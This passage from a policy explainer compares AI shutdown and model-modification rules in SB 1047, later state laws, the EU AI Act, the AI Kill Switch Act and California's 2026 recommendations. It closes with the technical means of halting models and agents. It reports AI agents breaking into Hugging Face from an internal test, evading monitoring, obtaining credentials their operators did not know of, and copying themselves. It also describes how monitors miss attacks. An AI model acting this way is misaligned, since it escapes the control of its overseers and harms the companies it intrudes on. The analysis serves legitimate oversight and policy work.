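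The committee's draft defined a full shutdown as stopping "any" of the listed items, so halting one training run might have been enough even if the finished model remained available to users. It also listed "a covered model" without specifying who had to control it. The enrolled text changed "any" to "all" and added "controlled by a developer".

The enrolled text did not define "control". The February draft had expressly included computers "remotely provided by agreement", which would cover rented servers. Even without those words, a developer renting machines would probably still have controlled the models on them. It is less clear whether the developer would have controlled a copy that a cloud partner hosted or a hospital ran privately, and that might have depended on their contracts.

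The February draft also lacked the instruction to consider critical infrastructure. The instruction addressed the risk that stopping a model could itself cause harm, for example if a power company relied on it. But it gave no guidance on how to weigh a blackout against the danger that prompted the shutdown, and the developer would have had to make that judgment quickly.

The February version of the bill expressly allowed a court to order a full shutdown or the deletion of a model's weights. The enrolled version mentioned neither, although its general provisions on injunctions and other relief might have allowed both.

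### Who answered for a modified model?

The February draft counted any modified copy of a model as a derivative, however much it had been retrained. Under a later version, a copy stopped being a derivative if its fine-tuning used more than 25% of the computation used to train the original. In June, the committee proposed a fixed threshold of 3×10²⁵ operations, and the enrolled bill added the condition that the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million.

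Under SB 1047, a fine-tuner would have become a developer with duties of its own only if it used at least 3×10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million on them. If a dollar bought 10¹⁸ operations, reaching the computing threshold would cost $30 million, so a company that spent $20 million on fine-tuning would not have qualified. If a dollar bought 10¹⁹ operations, reaching it would cost only $3 million, and the company would still have had to spend more than $10 million to qualify.

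Below the threshold, the bill made the original developer responsible for taking reasonable care over the modified model, even if a stranger had modified it. The developer could have been liable only for harms that its creation, storage, use or release of the model had caused or materially enabled. According to the supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, judges would often ask whether the wrongdoer could have caused the harm without the developer's actions. Above the threshold, the modified model counted as a new covered model, and the fine-tuner had to build a shutdown capability, write a protocol and test the model like any other developer.

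The Assembly committee doubted that the original developer could carry this responsibility. It noted that 3×10²⁵ operations was nearly a third of the main threshold for computation, but OpenAI had said that its models' behavior began to change after fine-tuning on just 50 to 100 examples. The committee estimated that this was about 200,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. The committee wrote that it was "not clear" that a developer could guarantee a model's safety across such a wide range of possible fine-tuning.

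Its remedy was to let a state body revise the compute thresholds starting in 2027, as evidence accumulated about how much fine-tuning makes a safe model unsafe. The final bill gave that power to the Government Operations Agency, but the agency could not have changed the $10 million condition, which would have adjusted automatically for inflation. Even if the agency had lowered the compute threshold to almost nothing, someone who removed a model's safeguards for $10,000 would not have become a developer. The original developer would have remained responsible for cheap modifications, which are the hardest to foresee or detect.

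The enrolled text also appears to contain a drafting mistake. The $10 million condition appeared in the definition of a derivative as well as in the definition of a new covered model. Read literally, the text counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so a copy stripped of its safeguards for $10,000 would have been neither a derivative nor a new covered model. This can't have been intended, since the June draft had no such condition and the supporters' summary treats any modified version as a derivative. The plain-text copy in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) shows that the bill also directed courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. Still, a developer sued over a cheaply modified model could have argued that the model was not a derivative.

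### What supporters and opponents argued

Supporters presented the shutdown duty as modest. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, it covered only models that developers controlled, and according to the supporters' summary, developers could choose their own method. Opponents were more worried about modification. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that responsibility should rest with the person who intended harm, because a developer could not foresee or block every use of its model. Narrowing the definition of full shutdown did not answer that objection, since the duty of care still covered derivatives outside the developer's control. For companies that publish weights, the duty of care was therefore the more serious of the two provisions.

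In a letter of July 23, Anthropic (2024) argued that developers should share responsibility for what others do with their models. A laptop manufacturer has no realistic way to stop a terrorist from using its product to plan an attack, but an AI developer can in principle train a system to refuse destructive work and to resist being taken over for it. Anthropic concluded that developers should investigate potentially catastrophic uses of their models and take reasonable measures against them. The argument is persuasive for unmodified models, but for modified ones it depends on whether the training survives modification, and the letter contains no evidence that it does.

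Anthropic did not support the bill at that stage. It wanted the state to stop prescribing the contents of safety protocols and focus on holding companies liable after a catastrophe. It did not object to the developer's shutdown duty, but it asked legislators to delete the whole section on computing clusters, including the operators' shutdown duty, arguing that the section's customer checks duplicated federal requirements. That argument doesn't explain why the operators' shutdown duty should be deleted too. The enrolled bill kept the section.

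Anthropic proposed that a fine-tuned model should count as a new model once the fine-tuning cost $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. For a model that cost $1 billion, the threshold would have been $100 million. The final bill used the $10 million figure without the percentage and kept the compute condition. Anthropic also wanted courts to order "full securing" instead of deletion, so that a minimal number of copies of the weights would be kept under strong security.

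By August 21, legislators had adopted many of Anthropic's proposals. In a letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain of this. Its remaining concerns included auditing, injunctions before any harm had occurred, and the customer checks required of cloud providers. The letter did not mention shutdown or fine-tuning.

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Elon Musk and Anthropic cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate AI, according to ThePrint. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal efforts, while the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) predicted that the bill would reduce innovation and weaken America's lead. These objections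 were to state regulation of frontier AI in general, and would have applied to almost any version of the bill.

Gibson Dunn's lawyers thought requirements to take technical steps would probably survive a constitutional challenge. They considered the risk assessments more vulnerable, because a court might treat them as government-compelled speech. On that view, the shutdown duty was more likely to survive a challenge than the modification requirement, which relied heavily on written assessments.

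### Newsom's reasons

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) cited neither provision as a reason for refusing to sign. He mainly objected to regulating models by their cost and the computation used to train them. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove equally or more dangerous, so a law aimed at the largest ones could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted rules based on empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

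The complaint about size dated back to the spring. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for an April 2 hearing, quotes industry groups arguing that the definition of a covered model was both too broad and too narrow. The objection affected both provisions indirectly, because the duties applied only to covered models and their derivatives. A small model trained from scratch on dangerous biology could have been exempt.

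Newsom's point about where a system is used is a weaker objection to these two measures. A developer may run the same model for a homework helper and a company's security team, and it needs to be able to shut the model down in either case. Someone seeking help with a biological weapon could also ask an ordinary chatbot, which isn't a high-risk setting in his sense.

Although he vetoed the bill, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a disaster before acting. He called for safety protocols and enforceable consequences, and accepted that a California-only approach might be warranted if Congress failed to act. *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), published the day of the veto, named three experts who would help the state develop guardrails: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes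 of Berkeley and Tino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

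## Which laws and bills require these measures at the end of 2026?

In September 2025, a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a less demanding bill also written by Wiener. It took effect in 2026, and New York and Illinois have approved similar laws. None of the three laws requires developers to be able to shut a model down. As of early December 2026, the main American proposals to require this were still bills or recommendations.

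### What the state laws require instead

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares nine texts on frontier AI, including SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315, and finds the same four elements in all of them. A developer writes a safety framework, publishes at least a redacted version, assesses the risks of its models, and takes measures to reduce those risks. The framework has to provide for rapid intervention when a risk becomes unacceptable, but the developer largely decides what that intervention is.

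Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to follow its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a company's framework says it will suspend a model within an hour if the model starts copying itself to outside servers, California could penalize the company for failing to do so. A competitor whose framework never mentions suspension would not violate that framework by leaving its model running.

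The frameworks cover only catastrophic risks, which *California SB 53* (2025) defines as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorized modification or transfer. This covers theft, and tampering by an employee before release, but not a customer who fine-tunes a model through the developer's service or anyone who downloads published weights and removes the safeguards. The other state laws also have security requirements, which CSIS describes as measures to keep unauthorized people away from the model and its weights.

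The laws differ more on reporting and outside checks. SB 53 generally gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while the RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, allows 72 hours. Illinois requires developers to hire an outside evaluator. Legislators in California and New York removed the same requirement from their bills before those bills became law.

### Why legislators dropped the shutdown duty in 2025

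CSIS wrote that the "kill switch provision has lost traction". It called the shutdown duty one of SB 1047's most controversial provisions and found no similar duty in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York. CSIS also studied a Massachusetts bill but did not include it in that list. It attributed the provision's decline to the influence of interested parties on state lawmaking, including feedback from AI companies.

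Newsom's advisers had also moved away from the idea of a kill switch. The experts he appointed after the veto published their report in June 2025, and Jackson (2025), in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'*, noted that it kept SB 1047's whistleblower protections but did not mention a kill switch. The advocates accepted this change. A California State Assembly analysis lists two of SB 1047's sponsors, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, among the sponsors of SB 53.

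The shutdown duty was probably dropped for political reasons. Wiener needed a bill that Newsom would sign, and companies opposed a transparency law less than one requiring specific technical measures. Nobody had shown since the veto that a shutdown duty was unworkable. Newsom's veto message had not objected to it, and the final version of SB 1047 applied it only to copies that the developer controlled.

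CSIS's analysis runs through June 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and two days later Lieu and Moran introduced their bill. By late September there was a second House bill, and Newsom had ordered his officials to study a kill switch.

### European law and the voluntary commitments

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires a way to stop AI systems in particular "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants or helping to run a power grid. Under Article 14, whoever oversees such a system must be able to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. A recruiter could therefore stop a screening tool while the underlying model kept running for other users, whereas the full shutdown in SB 1047 would have stopped the model itself.

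The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them. For most systems defined by their use, the new date would be December 2027 at the latest. Article 15, one of these rules, requires high-risk systems to withstand outsiders who try to alter their behavior by exploiting vulnerabilities. This is a cybersecurity rule, so it offers little protection against someone who fine-tunes a model with permission.

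A separate part of the Act, on general-purpose AI, covers frontier models. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. Developers of models with systemic risk have extra duties. The Commission has been able to enforce this part of the Act since August 2, 2026. Under Article 93, it may request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw the model from the market, or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

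European law lets an official demand that a model come off the market, but it doesn't require developers to build a shutdown mechanism in advance. The power is better suited to a slow problem than to an emergency, since the Commission would normally evaluate the model or talk to the developer first. It applies only to the European market, so a model withdrawn there could keep running in California.

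The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has the clearest current wording on modification. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories promise safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)", taking into account how they release the model. Jailbreaking means getting past a model's safeguards with cleverly written requests. Like SB 1047's duty of care, this promise is harder to meet for a company that publishes its weights. The Code doesn't define how much robustness is "sufficient". Meta, which has published the weights of many of its models, declined to sign.

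The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, which companies first made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, are looser still. According to CSIS, 20 leading AI companies have signed them. The signatories promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. A company could keep this promise without having any means of stopping a model quickly, although some press reports called it a kill switch. On modification, the commitments mention security for unreleased weights.

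Microsoft's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, from September 2026, sets rules for the company's own models. They must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task if the only way to finish it is to work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027. Even if training made a model accept shutdown, someone would still have to build the mechanism for shutting it down.

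China's interim measures for generative AI services, in force since 2023, require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, correct the model through further training, and report to the authorities. This duty applies to particular outputs, so a provider can meet it while the model keeps running.

### Whom the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) is the most detailed American proposal for a shutdown duty since SB 1047. It would add a section to the Homeland Security Act and put the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, in charge of carrying it out. Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to issue rules requiring companies to maintain a shutdown capability.

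The bill would cover a company that operates a sufficiently expensive AI system, offers "such technology" to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. It exempts companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

Read strictly, the U.S. House of Representatives text requires the same system to meet all three conditions. A company that earned $2 billion from one model in 2026, retired it that December, and offered only its successor in 2027 would fall outside the Act for all of 2027, because it would no longer operate the old model and the new one would have earned nothing in 2026. AI companies replace their models often, so this could happen to a large developer. The Secretary could close the gap when updating the definitions, for example by counting revenue from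 a whole family of models.

Congressman Ted Lieu has said that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, which he called "a difficult problem" because a developer cannot fix a model once people have downloaded it. He didn't rule out including them in an alert system later. His statement that the bill would not affect open-weight models is correct for downloaded copies, but not for copies that a large enough company hosts for customers.

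### What a covered company would have to be able to do

The bill requires a company to be able to stop inference, terminate users' access, suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use, and shut the technology down. It doesn't explain how shutting down differs from stopping inference, but its definition of an AI system includes software and hardware that operate autonomously by using AI. Shutting down an agent might therefore mean stopping the surrounding software as well as the model, so that tasks already under way do not continue.

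H.R. 9917 also does not specify how quickly a company must be able to use the four abilities. Unless the Secretary's rules set a deadline, a company could claim to have them even if using them took a week. SB 1047 required the capability to "promptly" carry out a full shutdown, though the meaning of "promptly" was open to dispute.

After an incident, the Secretary could order the company to suspend accounts that either of them has identified as posing a risk. This could be a risk of a serious incident, a violation of law, or even just a violation of the company's terms of service.

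When writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider graduated responses to evidence of a credible risk. A company might slow a model down, limit who can use it, give it less computing power, disable one of its capabilities, suspend it, or move customers to a backup system or an earlier version. For example, if a coding agent started deleting the logs of its own activity, the company could first cut off its access to customers' files, then move customers to last month's version, and shut the new version down only if the behavior continued. The Secretary would also have to consider whether a measure might disrupt critical infrastructure. But the bill only requires the Secretary to consider all this, so the final rules could leave it out.

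CISA would also have to publish voluntary standards for shutting down a covered system within 180 days of enactment. The mandatory rules are due at 90 days, so for up to three months companies could be required to maintain a shutdown capability without official guidance on what makes one good.

### Incidents and emergency orders

Almost everything else in the bill depends on the term "covered incident". It means any of the following, if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing":

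- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a system down;
- conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

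Only the bill's item on deaths and damage requires any harm, although its sponsors have described the bill in terms of catastrophe. A press release from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu called it a kill switch for systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", and PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* repeated the phrase. The bill's examples of loss of control include a system altering its safety restrictions or getting hold of its own weights, but the general definition has no minimum level of seriousness. An AI customer service agent that learned to close complaints without resolving them would be pursuing an unintended goal. If that counts, companies with millions of users could have to send the department a great many reports, each within 15 days of learning of the incident.

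In other cases the definition is too narrow. Researchers might discover that a popular model gives accurate instructions for making a biological weapon, which nobody has yet used. If the model had not hidden anything or resisted anyone, there would be no covered incident until at least 10 people had died or the damage had reached $100 million, unless the Secretary interpreted "unintended goal" very broadly. The FRONTIER Act handles this case better because its suspension power depends on an imminent catastrophic risk.

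The Secretary may issue an order only after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a covered incident "has occurred". The order must be proportionate to the incident. The company must carry out the order, preserve the weights and the system's activity data, notify operators and users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The sponsors also cite the June order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models, but their bill would have authorized that order only if a covered incident had already occurred.

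A company that objects has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal, so a company that uses its full 48 hours might wait a week from the order for an answer. The company may also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days, but the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule.

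### Penalties, defects and audits

The fine for violating an emergency order can reach $20 million a day. That is nearly 15 times the average daily revenue from a model that earns its developer $500 million a year. But a company that earns $36.5 billion a year takes in $100 million a day, so it could defy the order, pay the maximum fine and keep four-fifths of the revenue. The Secretary would need more than fines against a company of that size, and the bill allows the Secretary to refer the matter to the Attorney General, who could ask a federal court to intervene.

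A clause in the bill could weaken the whole duty by providing that a "technical defect that results in a violation" doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. The clause makes sense for paperwork or a faulty log, but it has no exception for emergency orders. If a company received a shutdown order, discovered that its switch didn't reach one data center, and took three weeks to fix the fault, the bill, read literally, would treat the company as having complied all along.

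Nobody would have to test the switch before an emergency, which makes the problem worse, although the Secretary could investigate and might add testing to the rules. The bill requires the Secretary to check only after a company confirms that it has carried out an order, using an audit, an on-site inspection or other forensic methods. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* similarly criticizes the current shutdown proposals, arguing that it is easy to authorize a shutdown but much harder to know what evidence should trigger one and whether the procedure works.

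The public might not find out either way, because federal, state and local freedom of information laws would not cover the nonpublic information that companies submit under the bill. Congress, however, would receive a report on each emergency order.

### Would the Act have covered the Hugging Face breach?

The bill's published text is stamped July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI admitted responsibility. Although the sponsors presented the bill as a response to the breach, the drafters could not have written this text with the breach in mind, which helps explain why it fits the case poorly.

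The main obstacle is the exclusion for structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test, and OpenAI said it "occurred during an internal evaluation". The department could answer that the test was no longer structured once the agents were moving through another company's servers. The bill's definition of red-teaming supports this, because it requires a controlled environment. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define, so OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the evaluation was still running and that everything the agents did was part of it.

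The bill's shutdown requirement arguably extends to expensive research prototypes that a company has not released. Public availability helps determine which companies are covered, but the definition of covered technology depends only on the cost of computing. Once a company qualifies because of a product it sells, the rules would require it to be able to stop inference of "a covered technology of such covered entity". Broadband Breakfast, however, sees another obstacle because the bill covers systems offered to third parties and OpenAI had not released the model that did most of the damage.

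On this wider reading, OpenAI would have had to be able to stop the prototype, but the Secretary might not have had the power to order OpenAI to stop it. The July events showed that a developer can act much sooner than an official, so the shutdown capability would have been more useful than the power to order a shutdown. Congress could remove most of the doubt with two small changes, stating that the capability requirement covers unreleased models and that an event stops counting as structured testing once it affects a system whose owner has not agreed to take part.

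### Other federal proposals

Representative Thomas Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, introduced the AI Emergency Button Act on September 24. It would require AI developers to install an emergency kill switch, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Feldgoise and colleagues list Kean's bill with H.R. 9917, Senate bill S. 5417 and Newsom's September order as recent proposals to require kill switches. They add that some of these proposals would also let officials order the use of the switches. House members from both parties now sponsor kill-switch proposals.

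The White House has relied on voluntary cooperation. A June 2 executive order asked companies to let the government measure their models' advanced hacking abilities and to give it access up to 30 days before wider release. CSIS reports that a federal testing center also has agreements with five developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI) to evaluate models before release. These arrangements may help officials spot a dangerous model early, but they do not require anyone to build a way to shut it down.

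### California returns to the idea

On September 18, 2026, almost two years after the veto, Newsom signed an order that revived the shutdown duty. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, said it brought back parts of the bill Newsom had rejected. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites as reasons AI agents that had worked to hack other companies, "in some instances undetected for months", and apparent attempts to use AI products to create biological weapons.

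An executive order cannot create a duty of this kind for private companies, so Newsom asked for recommendations. He gave the state's Government Operations Agency until November 16 to report on whether several changes to California law are technically feasible and likely to be effective. One change would require a kill switch for frontier models, with ongoing checks that it works by an independent verification organization, a private body that the state approves to assess AI systems. Newsom also asked about placing these organizations inside AI companies, having them verify the companies' safety documents, and adding loss-of-control incidents to the events companies must report.

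Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) names the four outside experts who advised the agency: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and three professors, Rob Reich, Alondra Nelson and Gillian Hadfield. The order had mentioned only a switch and its verification. According to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the recommendations the state published on November 18 would also let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and require companies to develop verified protocols for containing risks and shutting down their models.

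Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a republished CalMatters story, explains that the state's power would apply when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. Developers of large systems would have to show that they can shut down their models. This requirement improves on SB 1047 and H.R. 9917, neither of which requires a company to show in advance that its shutdown switch works. The recommendations would also cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

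Besides shutdown, the recommendations would have the state set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and allow the government to limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI. The governor's summary does not mention making safeguards resist modification. Officials were reacting to agents that had escaped from tests. Tamper resistance would not have stopped the agents, because nobody had altered their weights without permission.

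Verification will take time to set up. Newsom's order gives the agency until May 1, 2027, to publish the application requirements for verification organizations, so a shutdown law passed early in the year might come into force before anyone was approved to check compliance. Auditors also may not be fully independent. An employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state Senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. To address this, the recommendations suggest that officials, not companies, might assign auditors to each evaluation.

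Safety advocates welcomed the report. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, who called the report "super useful" and said it included detailed guidance on emergency shutdown powers. Tino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, told CalMatters that the company was encouraged by the progress on issues such as independent evaluation. Cuéllar was one of the three experts Newsom chose to work on guardrails after the 2024 veto.

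Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with the Legislature to put "real shutdown authority into law". Legislators can introduce bills from December 7. Some advocates wanted action sooner, including AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, which urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers.

California is also using existing law. The week Newsom published the recommendations, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for its agents' cyberattacks.

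The table shows which of the main texts contain each measure.

| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Shutdown capability | Official power to stop a model | Protection against modification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Approved | None | None | Security for weights |
| EU AI Act | Law, applying in stages | Stop procedure for high-risk systems | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall general-purpose models | High-risk systems must withstand outside attackers |
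| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | No general requirement | None | Safeguards "sufficiently robust" against fine-tuning attacks |
| Seoul commitments | Voluntary | Promise not to develop or deploy if risks stay too high | None | Security for unreleased weights |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In House committee | Four abilities | Homeland Security, after an incident | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House | No separate duty | Commerce, for imminent catastrophic risk | New risk assessment after a substantial modification |
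| California recommendations | Not yet a bill | Required, with a demonstration | State, in an emergency | None in the governor's summary |

### Could federal law block the state measures?

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) could limit what California does next. Broadband Breakfast reports that the introduced version would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. The list doesn't include shutdown, so California could argue that it may still require developers to build a switch. The bill would be more likely to block the requirements that make the switch credible. The 48-hour deadline plainly concerns incident reporting, and a requirement for an outside organization to test the switch looks like a third-party audit. Without outside testing, California might have a shutdown requirement that only the developer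 could check.

The bill's sponsors may be changing their position on state laws. On November 19, Representative Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic cosponsor, published a summary of a version that would override state laws only if they protect people less than the federal law does. No revised bill text had been published by late November. The sponsors' June draft would have blocked state rules for three years.

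Lieu does not object in principle to federal law replacing state rules, and said in December 2025 that it could do so once Congress had set a "reasonable standard". But he would reject a bill that made the federal standard a ceiling, and Newsom likewise called on Congress to adopt California's plan or treat it as a floor. H.R. 9917 does not block state shutdown laws, so if both it and a California law passed, a developer could answer to two authorities. Homeland Security could act only after a covered incident, while California could act in whatever the Legislature defined as an emergency.

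H.R. 9917 was still with the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. If Congress doesn't, the bill will lapse and a member will have to reintroduce it. Lieu will then be in a stronger position to promote it, because Democrats will control the House and he will chair their caucus, the party's fourth-ranking post there. House Democrats elected him on November 18.

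## How would a running model be shut down?

The AI Kill Switch Act lists what a company must be able to stop, but it leaves the method to the company and to rules that the Department of Homeland Security would write later. A single switch could not shut down a frontier model, because the model runs as many copies on many machines, some of which may belong to other companies. An agent may also cause harm on computers other than the ones running the model.

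Feldgoise and colleagues, who write for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sort the shutdown options into "intervention levels", which range from the chips and buildings a model needs to the software and network connections that let it act. Each level has an "intervention owner" with the technical control to carry out a shutdown there. Actions at each level can be narrow or broad. For example, a network operator could block one internet address or a large group of them, and a data center could disconnect one chip or the whole building.

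Before ordering any action, an official would have to know where the incident is coming from, which action would end it with the least disruption, who can take that action and how to contact them, and how to check that it worked. During the Hugging Face breach, it took about a week just to find out where the incident was coming from.

### Training runs and the developer's own servers

A training run is the easiest thing to stop. It is a single job in which thousands of chips constantly exchange results, so an engineer can cancel it with a command, usually within minutes. If the developer rents the machines, their owner can also end the run by cutting off the developer's access.

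Canceling a training run does not delete its checkpoints. A checkpoint saved the day before is a usable model, and anyone with access to the file can resume training from it or use it for inference. Someone therefore has to find and lock every saved copy, which OpenAI struggled to do in July.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists controls that could work at the data center, including kill switches in chips, limits on the connections between chips, and outside measurements that reveal what kind of work the machines are doing. Limits on connections would hinder training but do little to stop a finished model from running, because training needs far more chips working together than inference does.

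Inference on the developer's own servers takes more steps to stop. A customer's request usually passes through a gateway, which checks the account and forwards the request to one of many servers holding the weights in memory. The developer can close the gateway to new requests almost immediately. It then has to end the requests in progress, stop the model on each server, and prevent the model from being restarted. Data center software normally replaces failed servers automatically, so it may restart the model if it registers the shutdown as a failure.

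Closing the gateway also doesn't block other routes to the model. Employees, researchers and automated tests often use internal connections, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from an internal test. Anthropic showed that a developer can end customers' access worldwide when it withdrew two models in June 2026, after what Small Wars Journal describes as the first enforcement of export controls against a live AI model. A full shutdown would also have to stop the company's own research copies.

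Shutting down a running model is not technically difficult for a company that knows where all its copies are. Hussein Abbass, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, considers an emergency shutdown possible in theory and practice when one operator fully controls a centralized system, according to RTL Today. He expects it to be much harder once AI programs have permission to act on other software and machines.

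### Copies on other companies' machines

A cloud partner that hosts a model can stop it by the same steps as the developer, and about as fast. The delay comes beforehand, when the developer has to contact the partner, convince it that the request is genuine, and settle whether the contract lets the developer require a shutdown. The partner's customers may also have fine-tuned versions of the model, which may run under other names. These will stay online if the partner switches off only the model the developer named.

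In a private deployment, the developer might keep some control through software that needs authorization from the developer's server each time the model starts. Otherwise, the developer's only options are to ask the customer to stop using the model or to go to court. A hospital that runs a model on a network with no outside connection could keep using it long after the developer had shut the model down everywhere else, and might not hear of the problem for days.

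Private copies are also hard for officials to find. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), points out that running a model takes far less computing power than training it. The sites that could run a dangerous model are therefore smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could train one. A government with a list of every large training cluster would still not know where the finished models were.

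### Agents that hold accounts elsewhere

An agent works in a loop in which its software describes the current situation to the model, the model chooses an action, and the software carries it out. Cutting off the model breaks the loop, so the agent can make no new decisions. But anything it has already started continues. A program it installed on another company's server keeps running, a payment it scheduled still goes out, and a second agent it started on a different developer's model keeps working.

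The agent's credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that let it into other systems, also still work after it is shut down. Only the organization that issued a credential can reliably cancel it, and until that happens, a person or another agent could use it. OpenAI could stop its agents, but it couldn't cancel the credentials they had obtained at Hugging Face.

The worst case is an agent that has copied itself to another machine, either with the model's weights or with only the software it needs to keep reaching a model. Responders must then find it before they can stop it. Michael Vermeer of RAND has explored using "hunter/killer" AI agents to track down and disrupt a rogue system, an approach Hall calls far more speculative than existing security tools. It would also mean releasing a second autonomous system onto other people's computers.

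### The escalation ladder

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses to an out-of-control AI in six escalating steps. Cutting the power comes last because it is the least precise and most costly.

| Rung | Response | Who acts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the agent | Developer or deployer | The agent hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
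| 2 | Voluntarily disconnect it from the network and revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The agent holds credentials or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines outside the developer's control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
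| 5 | Compel others to disconnect the network | Internet carriers and exchanges, data center operator | Many private parties have to act, one missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6 | Disconnect the facility from the electrical grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers outside the United States |

The most basic measures already show weaknesses. Colgan and colleagues see signs from testing that agents may be able to evade monitoring, and they note that agents have acquired and used credentials their operators didn't know about. Axios reports a test in which Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times against 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks every time, caught eight every time, and caught the other 12 only some of the time. A shutdown procedure that waited for the monitoring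 to raise an alarm would never have started for the 20 it always missed. Anthropic designed the attacks specially, so the results don't show how often the monitoring would catch everyday misbehavior.

OpenAI's stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". These would remove the delay while staff decide what an alert means, and might have prevented the mistake of June 27, when staff let the run continue. They would not help with an attack that the monitor misses.

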